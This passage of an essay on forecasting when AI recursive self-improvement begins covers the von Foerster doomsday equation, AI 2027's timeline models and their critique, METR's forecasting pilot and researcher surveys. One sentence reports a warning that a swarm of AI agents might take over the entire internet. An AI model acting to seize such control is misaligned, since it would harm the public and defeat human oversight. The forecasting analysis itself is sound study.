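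Investors can also change the date, because their funding affects how many chips companies can afford. If growth in compute supplies half of AI progress, as in Cotra's example, and a loss of funding stops that growth, progress slows to half its pace or less, since experiments need chips too. So far, investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the wait, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause.

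Secrecy makes the date of onset harder to observe and may also change it. A company that keeps its best model for internal use could pass onset (b) months before outsiders find out. If it also keeps its methods secret, rivals learn less from it and may progress more slowly. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's would make the date easier to observe, provided they could publish what they found.

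### Forecasts that influence decisions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on people's choices. When recursive self-improvement begins also depends on people's choices, which forecasts can affect. Amodei's September essay warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and gave this as a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

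A prediction that recursive self-improvement will begin early might help to delay it if companies and governments respond by slowing down, or bring it forward if they race to get there first. Historical data provide little evidence about which response is more likely, because no government has faced this decision before.

A forecaster can account for human decisions by giving a separate forecast for each possible choice. Suppose someone gives onset (b) a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and a 20% chance if governments do. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The two conditional forecasts can stay the same when the politics change, and readers who disagree about the chance of a slowdown can replace the 30% with their own number.

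Publishing the overall probability of onset may change it. If the 48% forecast alarms enough people to raise the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50%, the probability of onset falls to 40%. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction in advance. For example, if the chance of a slowdown always equalled the published probability of onset, a forecast of 43% would remain correct after publication. Nobody knows how people would react, so a forecaster should publish the conditional probabilities along with the overall probability.

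## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Forecasters have been predicting dates for runaway growth and superhuman machines for more than 60 years. The most famous date was 13 November 2026, and a few of the dates have now passed.

### The population equation of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they get more crowded. People can cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger human population would be better at supporting itself and would grow faster. In the form dA/dt = kA^p, their equation has an exponent of about 2. Its solution is:

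N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), a biologist says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

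| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For three decades, the world's population was slightly larger than the equation predicted. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed says the equation began to fail around 1993.

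The population's growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate the equation required. The population itself stayed above the curve for almost two more decades, but only because it was already above it when growth fell short. Someone checking an AI forecast should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

Growth stopped following the curve because people chose to have fewer children. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a loop in which more people produced better technology, which supported more people, until better technology stopped leading to larger families. AI might restart the loop by letting money buy researchers directly. This would remove the cause of the 1960 forecast's failure, but a shortage of chips, for example, could still stop an AI loop.

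Von Foerster and his two colleagues had said only what would happen if population growth continued as before. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday date to prove right. The three wanted society to control its own growth, and calculated that this would take families of just over two children, which is close to the current world average.

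The curve also fits the past poorly. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted it with modern data and found that hyperbolic growth lasted only from about 1700 to 2000. A slower curve fits the preceding millennia and goes to infinity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted their date to within 110 years. On the newer data, she would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because her records gave no sign of the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko now forecasts that population will peak at 8.2 billion in 2030, while the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s.

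### Dates for machine intelligence

In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Solomonoff's 1985 paper listed milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than any one person. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave two dates, 2029 and 2045.

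| Forecaster | Claim | Method | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Mostly judgement | Missed, at least 26 years too early |
| Solomonoff | Research community grows 100-fold within about 11 years of machines joining it as equals | Growth equation | Open, since AI does not yet match human researchers across the board |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Trends in computer hardware | Open, though right that it would not come before 2005 |
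| Kurzweil | AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2029, and a singularity follows in 2045 | Accelerating growth in computing | Both open |

Good was wrong about the date, but that error doesn't test his growth curve, because he expected the explosion to start only once the machine existed. Kurzweil's dates are still open, but part of his curve has already failed. He expected the doubling time of computing power per dollar to keep shortening from about a year, but it is now roughly two years or more. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, as he predicted, much of the reason will be better algorithms and far higher spending rather than the accelerating hardware gains he expected.

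Solomonoff made the opposite mistake about hardware, since the four-year doubling time he assumed turned out to be too slow.

### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on a much shorter record than von Foerster's. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on AI 2027, so his praise is not independent.

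In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The authors considered this plausible, but none of them gave 2027 as their median date for superintelligence.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used METR's time horizons to estimate when the first of these steps would happen. The pseudonymous physicist titotal describes the simpler of its two methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The method started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a "superhuman coder" would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought ten years. Both gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and 40% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

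The doubling times on the accelerating curve add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after that time, wherever it starts. The table shows the time to reach each target without the effect of AI's help with research, which the forecasters added to both curves.

| Start and target | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
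| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 45 months | 234 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays reaching the ten-year target by only eight months on the accelerating curve. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

titotal accepts that a curve like this could still be a good approximation over a short period. The bigger problem is that the date depends heavily on the 10%, which had little evidence behind it and which the original simulation treated as certain. At 5%, the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite.

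Running the model backwards exposed another weakness. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%. Forecasters can run this kind of test before publishing. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. Lifland, one of the model's creators, agreed that the graph was not representative, although his colleagues had been plotting new AI models on it as weak evidence for the forecast.

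Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged some mistakes and paid titotal $500, but maintained that the criticisms did not change their main conclusions. They also argued that publishing a flawed model lets others criticise and improve it. Lifland's revised model from mid-2025 treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder to 2030, about two years later than before.

In 2026 the group's forecasts for the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed their April revision to AI coding agents improving faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. By August, Lifland and colleagues were describing "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. By then, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two years in eight months, which makes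 it a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The longest time horizon METR had measured, at 50% success, grew about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. The table compares this with the growth each curve would have given over those 20 months.

| Curve | Growth in 20 months |
|---|---|
| METR's original trend, doubling every seven months | 7-fold |
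| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 22-fold |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | 48-fold |
| Measured | 27-fold |

The forecasters were right to expect faster growth than METR's original trend. But METR's measurements can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so they fit both of AI 2027's basic curves. The version that included AI's help did worse. With one forecaster's central inputs, its accelerating curve put the horizon at 1.5 months by mid-2026, a level AI did not reach.

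Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their scenario's other predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%.

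At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about mid-2027 to the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. On this evidence, the scenario was early by months or by a year or two, a small error compared with Good's.

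METR's November assessment of Anthropic points the other way. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that AI progress is several months ahead of AI 2027, and Cotra thinks it implies much shorter timelines than AI 2027 projected. In the scenario, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was already a two- to threefold speedup. The low end of METR's range, however, is a speedup of only about 1.4 times, less than the scenario predicted for early 2026.

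Both results could be right, because the grades for the scenario's predictions cover many kinds of progress, including benchmark scores, while METR estimated how fast one company's research was moving. AI may have become useful to researchers sooner than its benchmark scores suggested. The scenario's central prediction, that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding, remains untested.

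### METR's forecasting pilot

AI 2027 described one possible future. METR (2025) instead asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other subjects, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. To meet that definition, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two.

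The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked what they would think if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The groups disagreed much less about the pace of progress when they assumed AI had this ability.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

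The question about acceleration is still open, but the 8% now looks low. The 90% acceleration on Epoch's index came just after the six-year baseline ended. Multiplying that faster pace by METR's later factor of 1.9 for Anthropic gives 3.6 times the old pace. Using METR's 1.4 for all developers instead gives 2.7, just short of the threshold. The comparison is rough because points on the index don't directly measure effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

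The pilot was small, only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them about the intelligence explosion argument. In this argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of them thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Their answers show what researchers thought before AI coding agents were widely used, but they are not a dated forecast, because the five years begin only after AI has taken over the research.

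The survey's date for human-level AI is easier to compare with earlier answers. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date at 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years earlier after a year of progress.

Researchers' predictions about nearer milestones have been tracked for longer. In a 2016 survey, researchers estimated when AI would reach particular milestones, such as winning at certain games. Their predictions for the following years earned a Brier score, which measures the average squared error of probabilities, of 0.21. A perfect score is zero, so this was only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Stretching or shrinking all their timelines by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse, which suggests the predictions were not strongly biased toward early or late dates.

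### Too early or too late

The old forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, while most of the recent ones have been too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which readers had criticized for repeating company hype, also underestimated progress.

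Forecasts of AI's effect on research show the same pattern. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that experts and superforecasters usually make similar forecasts, and that when the forecasts differ, experts tend to predict more progress. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the experts' forecasts will look more accurate.

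These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they all come from the same period, and one unexpectedly good year for AI could make hundreds of forecasts too late. AI 2027's grade also shows that not everyone underestimated progress.

A single result can do little to show who forecasts better. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% are equally likely to be the right probability of a threefold acceleration. Their confidence in the experts' figure should rise to 71% if the acceleration happens, but fall only to 47% if it does not. Most forecasts about recursive self-improvement do not yet have even one such result to be checked against.

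Forecasters who have already adopted METR's faster doubling times should be careful not to move their dates earlier again to correct for older forecasts that were too late. The faster trend and the errors in those forecasts reflect the same burst of progress.
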